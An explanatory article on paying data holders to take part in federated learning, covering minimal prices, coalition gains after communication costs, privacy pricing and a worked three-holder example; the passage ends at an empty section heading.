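# Paying data holders to join federated learning: minimal prices, coalition gains and staying in

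## What the coordinator buys and what data holders give up

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns the updated copy, and a central server merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but often too private to collect. Hospitals and banks have since tried it because privacy law and commercial secrecy keep them from pooling their records.

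Federated learning specifies where the data stay but not why anyone should take part. The coordinator combines the trained copies of the model and earns from the finished version. It depends on data holders, the people, devices or organisations that train those copies on their own data and can refuse to do so.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a score for how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers. A lower loss means a better model. Under federated averaging, the procedure that McMahan and colleagues introduced, training runs in rounds:

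1. The coordinator picks some data holders and sends them the current model.
2. Each one trains that model on its own data, often going through the data several times.
3. Each one sends back its new parameters. This message is the update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, weighting each by the number of samples behind it, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round.

With m for a holder's sample count and θ for its parameters, step 4 is

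new θ = (m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂ + … + mₖθₖ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

so a holder with 3,000 records counts three times as much as one with 1,000.

The coordinator pays data holders for the improvement it gets by averaging models trained on their separate data. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on handwritten digits, using two models trained on separate sets of 600 images. When the models shared a random starting point, their average had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than the best model trained on either small set. Averaging models that began from different random starting points gave a bad model.

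Step 2 also shifts work onto the holders. McMahan and colleagues estimated that phones upload at 1 MB per second or less, so they had each phone compute more between uploads. That cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a baseline that averages after every training step.

The coordinator can average only the updates that arrive, and uploads sometimes fail, for instance when a phone loses its connection. Upload reliability is the probability that a holder's update reaches the coordinator in a given round.

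### Phones and hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings, and their economics differ a good deal.

In the "cross-device" setting, the data holders are phones or sensors. A typical task takes one to ten days to train and uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and between 100,000 and 10 million in total. Most devices take part at most once, and the coordinator should expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out. Google and Apple train models for their Gboard and QuickType keyboards this way. The company gets a better product, and phone owners get it only when the company ships the finished model, whether or not their phones helped train it. The owner of a roadside sensor may never use the model.

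In the "cross-silo" setting, the data holders are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). They are nearly always reachable and want the model for themselves. Medicine is the standard case. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) simulated joint training on blood counts from 35,315 people at 25 centres. Models trained jointly predicted significantly better than models trained at each centre alone, and about as well as models trained on all the data in one place.

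How much a hospital gains from joining depends on how much data it already has, which matters for payment. A second medical study, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026), trained models on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems to predict twelve outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Federated averaging performed almost as well as pooling all the records in one place, and most of the gain arrived within five to ten rounds. But pooling did little for sites that already had plenty of data. With the longer of two training schedules, it raised the average ROC-AUC (the chance that the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not) from 0.810 to 0.816. Models that a hospital trained alone became competitive after about 3,000 training examples, and the smallest of the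 three systems had 22,000 stays. A hospital of that size has little reason to join for the model alone, though a small or new one has a strong reason.

The costs also fall differently in the two settings:

| Cost of taking part | Phones and sensors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The owner's device does the training, usually while idle | The organisation's own machines; most projects are small |
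| Energy | The owner's electricity or battery | The organisation's electricity |
| Upload | The owner's connection; often the main bottleneck | Usually a minor worry |
| Delay | Small if training waits until the device is idle | Staff time, and waiting for partners to finish a round |
| Privacy | The owner's, if an update gives something away | The organisation's, which answers to patients or customers and to regulators |
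| Set-up and approval | Mostly the company's, through the app | Each organisation's engineers and lawyers |

Federated learning's selling point is that data stays with its holder, but an update can still reveal something about that data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one parameter for each word, where the parameters that change show exactly which words the user typed. Attacks are harder, but still possible, when the model is a large neural network and the coordinator sums updates over many users.

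### Why a data holder might refuse

Companies that train models on phones mostly keep the burden too small for users to notice, by training only when a phone is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. This works for a keyboard app, but less well when the coordinator needs training at a particular hour, or relies on battery-powered sensors or on people concerned about what an update might reveal.

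Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call the general difficulty the "participation dilemma". A holder bears its costs immediately, while the benefit is delayed, uncertain and shared by everyone. This encourages free-riding, in which a holder sends back the model it received, perhaps disguised with a little noise, and collects the improved model at the end without having trained anything. When the holders are organisations, they may also be competitors, and Avent and colleagues note that a firm may fear its data will help a rival that contributes less and receives the same model.

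For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, including hospitals, banks, software platforms and universities. They talked about engineers' time, matching data formats (one bank's "address" is another's "location"), getting approval from each legal team, and intellectual property. Few worried about computing or communication. They also raised the imbalance seen in the hospital data, where the members with the least or poorest data stand to gain most. As a result, these networks tend to form among organisations of similar size, where an equal share looks fair.

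Data holders must keep their approvals valid throughout training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the whole study may be in breach if one hospital's ethics approval expires mid-study and its machine keeps contributing. They also cite a review in which only about 5% of health-care studies of federated learning involved real deployment. Boutros (2026) adds in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that data holders who join risk getting a shared model with unexpectedly uneven accuracy.

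Kuo and colleagues report from interviews that organisations and platforms do not actively consider the incentive schemes researchers have published, and instead rely on contracts, one trusted coordinator and case-by-case negotiation. One interviewee said that clients were easy to convince because a research programme compensated them. So data holders are sometimes paid, but formal methods for setting the payment are still mostly proposals.

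### The bargain

Any method of paying data holders to join starts from each holder's outside option, which is what the holder gets by staying out, usually a model trained on its own data. Individual rationality means that no holder is worse off by joining than by staying out. A holder's minimal price, which economists call its reservation price, is the lowest payment at which it agrees to join.

The coordinator can pay data holders only from what the joint model earns after communication costs, and it must pay each holder at least that holder's minimal price. If the minimal prices add up to more than the money available, that group of holders should not train together, though a smaller group might. If money is left over, how the coordinator divides it affects whether members stay or leave for another group.

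Cengis Hasan's 2021 workshop paper, *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning*, describes a "model aggregating entity" that assigns a money value to every coalition, meaning every group of holders who might train together. Each holder names a minimal price, which rises with the quality of the model it can train alone and with the reliability of its uploads. A coalition is affordable if its value, minus communication cost, covers its members' prices.

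*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) corrects three errors in the 2021 workshop paper. In the earlier version, all coalitions fed one shared model, so membership did not affect training; now each coalition trains its own model. The earlier paper also reasoned that if a merger raises the total value, every member must prefer the larger group, but one member's share can shrink even as the total grows. And it treated an arrangement that no single holder wants to leave as the best one available, when it may be only a local optimum. Two smaller corrections also matter in practice. The old average was undefined when every upload failed, so the new rule keeps the previous model in that case. The old paper also assumed that merging two groups never gives a loss above the average of their separate losses, an inequality Hasan now calls generally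 false when members' data differ.

In the 2026 paper, the coordinator runs the model as a service and collects the benefit, while holders receive payments and, where relevant, access to the service. Hasan sets aside the case of a cooperative whose members own the model. These assumptions fit a company buying updates from device owners better than they fit the networks that Kuo and colleagues heard about, where a leading member often acts as coordinator and everyone receives the final model. In those networks, the "money" has to stand for what the model is worth to its users, which is harder to measure than revenue.

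Most other work on paying data holders addresses the problem that the coordinator does not know their costs. In a reverse auction, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe as the most common type of auction in federated learning, holders bid what they want for an update and the lower bids win. In contract theory, the coordinator designs agreements to motivate holders whose abilities and data it cannot observe. Pricing models are often Stackelberg games, in which one side moves first, for example by announcing a reward, and the other responds. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) reviews several of these, including one in which many buyers have the advantage of moving first. Some schemes price only one cost. *JSAM* (2026), for example, compensates holders for lost privacy but not for computing or communication. Hasan assumes that the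 coordinator knows all the relevant values and asks which groups can form and stay together. This assumption is strong, since a holder usually knows its own costs better than any buyer does.

### Three holders

In an invented example, three data holders, A, B and C, could each train alone or join with one or both of the others. A holder's standalone loss is the loss of the model it trains only on its own data. Its communication cost is the amount of money it adds to the cost of any coalition it joins.

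| Holder | Standalone loss | Upload reliability | Communication cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 10 |

A has the best model of its own, the steadiest connection and the highest connection cost. C ranks lowest on all three.

If they train together, the loss depends on which updates arrive, so the figure for each coalition is an expected loss, an average over the possible successes and failures:

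| Coalition | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.25 |

A model's benefit, in the same units of money, is 100 divided by its loss. Every coalition trains a better model than any of its members could alone. But the loss for all three is the same as for A and B, so once A and B have joined, adding C's data doesn't improve the model, and C still has a minimal price and a communication cost.

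## Finding the lowest price a data holder will accept

A coordinator needs to know each data holder's minimal price to tell which groups it can afford. To calculate this price, Hasan's 2021 paper starts from the quality of the model a holder can train alone, while Hasan's 2026 paper starts from what joining costs the holder. The two prices can move in opposite directions when a holder's circumstances change. A more general calculation of everything the holder gains and loses by joining helps show where each price applies.

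### The value of the holder's own model

In 2021 Hasan wrote the minimal price as

minimal price = f(upload reliability / standalone loss)

where f is an increasing function that turns model quality into money. For A, B and C, f multiplies by 100, which matches the rule that a joint model's benefit is 100 divided by its loss:

- A: 100 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 180
- B: 100 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 100
- C: 100 × 0.6 / 1.0 = 60

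A's own model has a benefit of 200 and nine in ten uploads arrive, so a buyer could expect a benefit of 180 from A's model alone. The price does not depend on a holder's costs, so two holders with equally good models and connections have the same price even if one spent ten times as much on training.

Hasan includes reliability on the grounds that a holder with a poor connection asks for less. But later in the 2021 paper, where Hasan writes out a holder's total earnings, the minimal price depends only on the standalone loss, so A, B and C would ask for 200, 125 and 100. Including reliability makes sense for a holder that would otherwise sell its model over the same connection, but not for a hospital that would otherwise run its own model in-house and have nothing to upload.

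### What joining costs

Hasan (2026) defines a holder's utility as the payment minus the cost of belonging to a coalition. The cost covers computing, energy, communication, delay and privacy, and can vary between coalitions. Hasan sets the utility of operating alone to zero, so the minimal price equals the cost. Most auction designs also treat cost as the minimal price, because a holder that wins with a bid below its cost loses money. Getting holders to reveal their costs is a separate problem for the coordinator.

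The simplest cost formula charges by the record. Zhan, Li and colleagues, in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, use

cost = (computing cost per sample + communication cost per sample) × samples

If a data holder has two costs per sample, 0.002 and 0.001, training on 3,000 samples costs it 9. In one scheme, the coordinator announces a total reward and splits it in proportion to the number of samples each holder uses. A holder joins only if its cost per sample is less than the total reward divided by the number of samples the others contribute. With a reward of 100 and 40,000 samples from the others, that limit is 0.0025, so a holder whose cost is 0.002 joins and one whose cost is 0.003 stays out.

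The communication term is the formula's weak point, because an update is the same size whether the holder trained on a hundred records or a hundred thousand. Zhan and colleagues have in mind machines that collect readings from nearby sensors, where some traffic does grow with the data, but the formula suits phones less well.

For phones and wireless sensors, engineers usually work out time and energy from the hardware:

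- computing time = cycles / F
- computing energy = κ × cycles × F²
- upload time = update size / upload speed
- upload energy = transmitter power × upload time

F is the processor's clock speed, κ is a constant that depends on the chip, and the total cycles are the cycles per record times the number of records times the number of passes through the data.

A phone that makes five passes through 3,000 records at 10 million cycles per record runs 150 billion cycles. At 1 GHz, with κ = 10⁻²⁷, this takes 150 seconds and 150 joules. Uploading a 5 MB update at 1 MB per second with a one-watt transmitter adds 5 seconds and 5 joules, so a round takes 155 seconds and 155 joules. At 2 GHz, the computing would take half as long but use 600 joules, so a coordinator that sets tight deadlines also increases its holders' energy use.

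A hundred such rounds use 15,500 joules, which costs about a tenth of a cent in mains electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same energy is more than a quarter of the capacity of a 15 watt-hour phone battery. A phone owner who wants to be paid is therefore unlikely to be concerned about the electricity bill. Battery drain matters more, and a company can avoid most of it by training only on idle, plugged-in phones.

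Organisations mostly face one-off costs. The engineers' time and legal approvals that Kuo and colleagues heard about do not grow with the number of records or rounds, so a longer project can cover them with a lower price per round.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, pair a payment equal to each holder's cost with a method for choosing how many samples each holder should contribute. They prove that the combination is strategy-proof, meaning that no holder does better by trying to game it, and that no other payment based on contributions has this property. Their holders all want a model of a certain accuracy, so each gets something from joining besides the money. But a holder with no use for the model would be indifferent between joining and staying out if it were paid only its cost.

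### A bad connection

Suppose that each upload attempt costs A 5 and that A keeps trying until one gets through. If the attempts are independent, the expected number is 1 divided by the reliability. When A's reliability halves, the 2021 price and the upload cost move in opposite directions:

| A's reliability | 2021 price | Expected upload cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 5 / 0.9 = 5.6 |
| 0.45 | 90 | 5 / 0.45 = 11.1 |

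In the training procedure of Hasan's 2026 paper, data holders don't resend failed updates, and the coordinator averages whatever arrives. A therefore spends 5 a round however reliable it is, and each update that reaches the coordinator costs 5.6 or 11.1, depending on A's reliability.

A's cost is the right guide to whether it will agree to join, because A has no reason to accept less money when half of its work is lost in transmission. The 2021 price is closer to what A's work is worth to a buyer, so it suits a coordinator setting a maximum offer. It is A's minimum only if A's alternative is to sell over the same unreliable connection.

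A coordinator that takes the 2021 price for A's minimum also counts reliability twice. The expected joint loss already allows for failed uploads, so a bad connection lowers both the coalition's value and the amount the coordinator thinks it must pay. A holder whose uploads usually fail would then seem cheaper to recruit than it is.

### What a holder gives up by joining

Neither of Hasan's prices mentions what the holder can do with the joint model. A holder that joins gets cash and the use of some model, and bears a cost. A holder that stays out keeps its outside option. It therefore joins if cash plus access minus cost is at least the value of staying out, which means that

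cash needed = cost of joining + value of staying out − value of access to the joint model

Hasan (2026) notes that a nonzero outside option can be subtracted from the holder's utility. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) lets each holder choose between the shared model and one trained only on its own data.

"Access" has to cover everything the holder can still use after joining, including its own model, and so the price depends heavily on the contract. Suppose that joining costs A 30 in staff time and computing, and that A's own model is worth 200 to it:

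| What A can use after joining | Worth to A | Cash A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because A signed its own model away | 0 | 230 |
| Its own model only | 200 | 30 |
| A slightly better joint model | 220 | 10 |
| A much better joint model | 300 | −70 |

A negative figure means A would pay up to 70 to join. Small hospitals are often in this position, and large ones are closer to the case in the third row.

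The lowest price a data holder will accept equals its cost of joining when joining changes nothing else for it. This is true of keyboard users, who get the improved model whether or not they join, so the model's value doesn't affect their choice. Earlier work treated the shared model as a public good, which nobody can be kept from using. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) instead treats it as excludable, so holders who stay out gain nothing from other people's data. A coordinator that can exclude outsiders can pay less cash, because access to the model is itself a reason to join.

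Competition affects both sides of the formula. If A's rivals also receive the joint model, access to it is worth less to A. But if the rivals would train together without A, staying out is also worth less, and A may have to join to keep up.

The 2021 price fits a holder that gives up the chance to sell its own model and gets no access in return. A, B and C are in that position. Each could sell its model over its own connection, but the agreement is exclusive. Their minimal prices are 180, 100 and 60, which exclude their communication costs of 25, 15 and 10 because the coalition pays those.

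### Privacy as a cost

Computing time and electricity have market prices, but privacy does not. Most work on paying for it in federated learning uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. The holder adds random noise to its update before sending it. In the version that *JSAM* uses, a noisy procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

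Pr[M(X) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) in S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance and ε (epsilon), the privacy budget, measures how much can leak. Ignoring δ, one record can make an output at most 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and 148 times when ε is 5. A smaller ε gives more protection but needs more noise, which makes the update less useful to the coordinator.

*JSAM* prices the loss in proportion:

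privacy cost = c × ε

where c is the holder's sensitivity, in money per unit of ε. A holder with a c of 4 needs at least 8 to accept an ε of 2, and at least 2 to accept an ε of 0.5.

In *Incentive Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021), each holder submits a schedule of its minimal price for each level of privacy loss, ε. The price is zero when ε is zero, because the noise then hides everything, and it never falls as ε rises. The holder also names the largest ε it will accept at any price. A coordinator that wants more accurate updates must pay the scheduled price for a larger ε, up to that limit. Holders add the noise themselves, which limits how well anyone, including the coordinator, can tell apart any two updates they might have sent.

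Training over many rounds makes the price harder to set, because each use of a holder's data consumes some of its privacy budget. To keep the total ε fixed, the noise per round must grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so a holder that takes part 100 times needs ten times as much noise in each round as one that takes part once. The payment should therefore depend on the total ε across all rounds.

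*JSAM* shows that the least sensitive holders can have the highest total privacy costs, because the coordinator selects them more often and buys more ε from them. For example, a holder with a c of 2 and a total ε of 6 bears a cost of 12, while one with a c of 10 and a total ε of 0.5 bears a cost of 5. Under *JSAM*, the coordinator may leave out the most sensitive holders altogether, because paying them is expensive and their heavy noise makes the average less accurate.

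*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) goes further and treats each holder's ε as something to trade. All of these schemes assume that holders know what a unit of ε is worth to them. A phone owner is unlikely to know this, and even a hospital's lawyers would struggle to price a unit, which loosens the privacy guarantee by a factor of about 2.7.

### When other people's data lower the price

A holder's privacy also depends on what other holders reveal. If A's patients resemble B's, anyone who has learned from B's data already knows a good deal about A's patients, so A protects less by staying out.

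*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) derives the lowest price a user will accept for sharing personal data with an online platform. In the model, the platform estimates some characteristic of each user, and leaked information is the reduction in the platform's average squared error about that user. A user loses v for each unit of leaked information, so her minimal price is v times the extra information that leaks when she shares, given what others have already shared.

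With two users whose characteristics have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and whose data contain noise of the same variance, the prices are:

- if only one of them shares: v / 2
- if both share: v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)) each

If v is 100 and the users are unrelated, each asks for 50. When both share, each asks for about 41 if their correlation is 0.5, and about 22 if it is 0.9. At 0.9, the platform pays 44 for both users' data, less than the 50 it would pay for one user's alone. Buying from both costs less than buying from one whenever the correlation is above about 0.85. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove more generally that no user's price rises when more people share.

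The minimal price then depends on what each user expects the others to do. At an offer of 30 each, with a correlation of 0.9, each user should do whatever they expect the other to do, so it is stable for both to accept or for both to refuse. The platform can resolve this by choosing prices at which everyone will choose to share.

Low asking prices are therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy. With a correlation of 0.9, both users sell even if they value their privacy at 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform.

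Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, finds that disclosing data can either help or harm third parties. In Sun's example, a retailer passes customer data to an insurer, which then changes its quotes to similar customers. This can leave customers who already had favourable terms worse off and benefit those the insurer had been pricing out. Some data holders might therefore welcome their neighbours' participation for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model.

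These papers concern firms that hold raw records about individuals. A noisy update reveals much less, so the discount is probably smaller in federated learning. Pricing by ε leaves out the discount completely, because differential privacy limits what a holder's own records add to the output and does not count what others' records reveal about that holder. To include the discount, a coordinator using *JSAM*'s formula would have to let c vary with the coalition. The cost in Hasan's 2026 paper can vary in that way, but the 2021 price cannot.

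### What people say they would charge

One recent survey comes from CNIL, the French data-protection regulator. For CNIL's *Monetisation of personal data* (2025), an online survey in December 2024 asked a representative sample of 2,082 people in France, aged 15 and over, whether they would sell their personal data and for how much. 65% would sell and 35% would not at any price. Those willing to sell named these monthly amounts:

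| Monthly price | Share of those willing to sell |
|---|---|
| Under €10 | 30% |
| €10 to €30 | 28% |
| €30 to €100 | 20% |
| €100 to €200 | 8% |
| Over €200 | 14% |

CNIL compared these answers with an estimate of what companies would pay, based on the value of data to advertisers on Meta's services, and arrived at a market price of about €40 a month for each service. Its supply curve seems to count everyone who named €30 to €100 as willing to sell at €38, since the share it gives at that price, 51% of all respondents, is the share who named any amount up to €100. If so, fewer people would sell at €38 than the curve shows, and the market price should be higher.

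CNIL itself expects real prices to be lower than €40, and expects some of the people who refused to sell to accept when offered actual money. It cites a German experiment in which the average selling price for a Facebook contact was €19 and between 10% and 20% of people never agreed to share. It also reports that people ask for more when the data are sensitive, when the buyer wants them for advertising, and when they also concern relatives. This last finding is in tension with the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a connection to other people lowers the price. The model assumes that users care only about their own privacy, but real people may also feel responsible for their family's.

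The compensation people demand for their data depends on how researchers ask. Heidel, Hagist and Schlereth (2021), in *Pricing through health apps generated data*, noted that earlier laboratory studies had produced very high demands. They instead had users of wearables and health apps choose between packages that varied the monthly payment, the type of data, who would handle the data and whether that party could sell them on. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* paid people real money to share identifiable psychological data. People were less willing to take part, and asked for more, when the experiment drew attention to the recipient's ability to profit by reselling the data, and the larger number of eventual recipients did not explain this. A coordinator that earns money from the joint model may meet the same reaction, even though no data leave the device.

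None of these studies covered federated learning, and no published study seems to have measured what people would charge to take part in it. *Caring Without Sharing* (2022), a proposal for collecting city data from volunteers' phones, notes that little is known about how users will perceive such systems, or whether keeping the data on the phone would ease their worries. The surveyed prices are for handing data over, so they are probably too high for a scheme in which people keep their data, but nobody knows by how much. A coordinator with many device owners could find out by offering randomly chosen groups different payments and counting how many people in each accept.

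## Working out what a joint model is worth after communication costs

A coordinator that knows every holder's minimal price still has to work out how much money each possible group would bring in. In 2021 Hasan defined this as

coalition gain = f(1 / expected loss) − communication cost

Here f is the same function as in the minimal price. For A, B and C it multiplies by 100, which gives these gains:

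| Coalition | Expected loss | Benefit | Communication cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 400 | 25 + 15 = 40 | 360 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 250 | 25 + 10 = 35 | 215 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 200 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 175 |
| A, B and C | 0.25 | 400 | 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 | 350 |

Adding C to A and B lowers the gain by 10, which is C's communication cost.

### Turning loss into money

Hasan's 2021 paper requires only that the benefit f rise as the loss falls, and it ends by calling for realistic gain and cost functions. Setting f to 100 divided by the loss is easy to follow, but it means that every halving of the loss doubles the benefit. Cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 adds 100, while cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 5,000, although customers might never notice such a small change. A real coordinator would have to derive f from its business, for instance by estimating how much fraud a bank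 avoids with each extra percentage point of accuracy.

For the image-recognition experiments in the 2026 paper, Hasan uses accuracy instead of loss:

benefit = λ × number of members × (accuracy − 0.10)

Here λ is a price and 0.10 is the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, so a model that does no better than guessing has no benefit. With λ at 10, two members with a 60% accurate model produce a benefit of 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10. Counting members makes sense if each one brings its own users to the model. But a third member that leaves accuracy unchanged would still raise the benefit from 10 to 15, whereas C adds nothing to the benefit of A and B. Which groups look worth forming can therefore depend on the choice of f.

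### When uploads fail

To calculate the expected loss, Hasan treats each upload as independent of the others. A and B, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, have four possible outcomes in a round. Suppose the loss is 0.1 when both updates arrive, and the model from before the round has a loss of 1.2:

| Outcome | Probability | Resulting model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both updates arrive | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Average of A's and B's | 0.1 |
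| Only A's arrives | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | A's own | 0.5 |
| Only B's arrives | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | B's own | 0.8 |
| Neither arrives | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | None in 2021; the old model in 2026 | 1.2 |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives 0.072 + 0.09 + 0.064 + 0.024 = 0.25.

When the coordinator receives no updates, the 2021 average is undefined because it divides by the number of samples behind those updates, which is zero. The expected loss then can't be computed, so the 2026 rule keeps the old model.

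Small groups with poor connections lose many rounds because no update arrives. In the 2026 experiments, where reliabilities ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, Hasan observed no update in 20.7% of rounds for single holders, 4.1% for pairs, 0.9% for groups of three and 0.2% for all four holders together. Shared causes of failure make such rounds more common. If A and B use the same network, and A's uploads fail only when B's do, both fail in 10% of rounds instead of 2%.

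Failures also give holders with good connections more weight in the model. If A and C have the same amount of data, A's update makes up 63% of the new model on average and C's 33%, and the old model makes up the rest. This matters most when the badly connected holders have data that nobody else has.

The 2021 and 2026 definitions also average in a different order. In 2021 Hasan averaged the loss and then turned it into money, which gives A and B a benefit of 100 / 0.25 = 400. In 2026 Hasan turns each outcome into money and then averages, which would give

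0.72 × 1,000 + 0.18 × 200 + 0.08 × 125 + 0.02 × 83 = 768

If the coordinator's income were 100 divided by the loss, it would earn 768 on average. Most of the gap arises because this f gives very high values to very low losses, and it should shrink over many rounds as good and bad luck partly cancel out. The running example keeps the 2021 order and the benefit of 400.

### Who pays for communication

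The 2021 paper is unclear about who bears the communication cost. Hasan says the cost arises when the coordinator receives the parameters, but then has the holders deduct it from their payments. If the coordinator covers the cost for A and B, it spends 40 and has up to 360 left to pay them. If the holders cover it, the coordinator can pay them up to 400, of which they keep up to 360.

Communication costs can be subtracted from the joint model's benefit or included in the data holders' minimal prices, and the result is the same as long as each cost is counted only once. Suppose A and B pay for their own connections and raise their minimal prices from 180 and 100 to 205 and 115. If the coordinator also subtracts 40 from the benefit, it counts the communication cost twice and undervalues the coalition by 40. It might then turn away a group it could afford. For A, B and C, the communication cost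 is included in the gain.

Holders on mobile networks usually pay the operator themselves. Ding, Gao and Huang (2023), in *Joint Participation Incentive and Network Pricing Design for Federated Learning*, give each holder this payoff:

payoff = reward − cost of using its data − network price − congestion cost

The operator can charge a different price in each time slot, and the congestion cost grows with the square of the traffic in that slot. With no other traffic, going from 10 uploads to 20 quadruples each holder's congestion cost and multiplies the total by eight. A group's communication cost is therefore no longer a sum of fixed individual costs such as 25, 15 and 10. Ding and colleagues also find that everyone does better when the operator sets its prices before the coordinator sets its rewards. If both choose at the same time, the coordinator may offer rewards that don't cover the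 network bill.

They leave out the coordinator's cost of sending the joint model to holders because they treat it as constant. A coordinator comparing groups of different sizes has to include it, since each extra member needs another copy.

Hasan's 2026 accounts avoid the confusion by giving each party its own lines. For an invented coalition of two holders whose model earns 100, they look like this:

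| Line | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: what the coordinator expects to earn from the model | B | 100 |
| Coordinator's cost: communication, averaging, running the service | C₀ | 20 |
| Holders' costs: computing, energy, communication, delay, privacy | d₁, d₂ | 15 and 10 |
| Surplus | W = B − C₀ − d₁ − d₂ | 55 |
| Payments | t₁, t₂ | 30 and 20 |
| Each holder's utility | U = t − d | 15 and 10 |
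| Coordinator's remainder | R₀ = B − C₀ − t₁ − t₂ | 30 |

The surplus doesn't depend on the payments. If the coordinator pays the first holder 5 more, that holder's utility rises by 5 and the remainder falls by 5, but the three still share 55. Communication appears on two lines because the coordinator and the holders each pay for their own traffic. No bill is counted twice as long as each one goes on a single line.

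### What communication costs now

The traffic in a training run depends on the size of the update, the number of rounds and the number of holders in each round, and it includes both uploads and downloads.

The image model in Hasan's 2026 experiments has about 137,000 parameters, or roughly half a megabyte at four bytes each. Language models have billions of parameters, so holders usually leave the model unchanged and train an adapter, a much smaller set of added parameters. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured 9 MB each way per holder per round for an adapter on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Sending the whole model would take 4.4 GB. A larger adapter on a three-billion-parameter Llama model takes 371 MB each way in *FedSRD* (2025), whose proposed compression method cuts the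 round trip from 742 MB to 74 MB.

A smaller model can generate more traffic than a larger one. In *FlowerTune*, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 26 language models for 15 rounds each. With four holders in each round, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini generated 21 GB of traffic in total, while the much larger Gemma2-9B generated 15.5 GB.

A coordinator on rented servers pays mainly for sending out the model, and not for receiving updates, as the 2021 paper has it. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists incoming data as free and outgoing data at about $0.12 per gigabyte to most of the world, falling to about $0.08 for heavy users. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* includes 100 GB of free outgoing data a month. Sending the 371 MB adapter to ten holders for 15 rounds costs about $6.50 at Google's rate, and nothing on AWS if the free allowance is unused.

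Each of those holders would move about 11.7 GB in both directions. At the average mobile data prices in Broadband Genie's *Global Mobile Data Price League 2026*, this would cost about $7.00 in the United States, $3.15 in the United Kingdom and $0.70 in India. Few phones could do this training, since the runs by Gao and colleagues needed between about 5 and 59 GB of graphics memory per holder. For organisations with that kind of hardware, network charges are tiny compared with the cost of staff time.

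Phones train smaller models, but very many phones take part. Suppose a company trains a 10 MB model for 1,000 rounds with 5,000 phones in each round. That is 5 million downloads, which would cost the company about $4,000 at Google Cloud's list prices.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system for Google's Gboard keyboard that removes most of this traffic. Each device encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and secure hardware on Google's servers does all the training. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data. Communication then depends on how much data a device sends rather than on the number of training rounds. But the data leave the phone, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has limitations, so some owners may want more money for taking part.

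A coordinator can also save on communication by stopping training earlier. In the hospital study by Burkhart and colleagues, the average ROC-AUC was 0.767 after one round, 0.779 after five and 0.781 after both 10 and 50. Running 50 rounds instead of 10 therefore took five times the traffic without improving the average.

Sending less in each round usually costs some quality. An adapter consists of two small matrices, and Franklin tested sending only one of them:

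- Training both matrices at first, then freezing one and sending only the other, cut traffic by 40.5% and raised the loss by 0.0063.
- Freezing one matrix from the start cut traffic by 61.9% and raised the loss by 0.0245.

Applying these figures to A and B shows how to weigh the two effects, although losses on different tasks aren't comparable. The 40.5% cut would save 16.2 of their communication cost of 40, but the higher loss would reduce the benefit by 9.8, so the gain would rise from 360 to about 366. The 61.9% cut would save 24.8 but reduce the benefit by 35.7, so the gain would fall to about 349.

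### Why a bigger group may not train a better model

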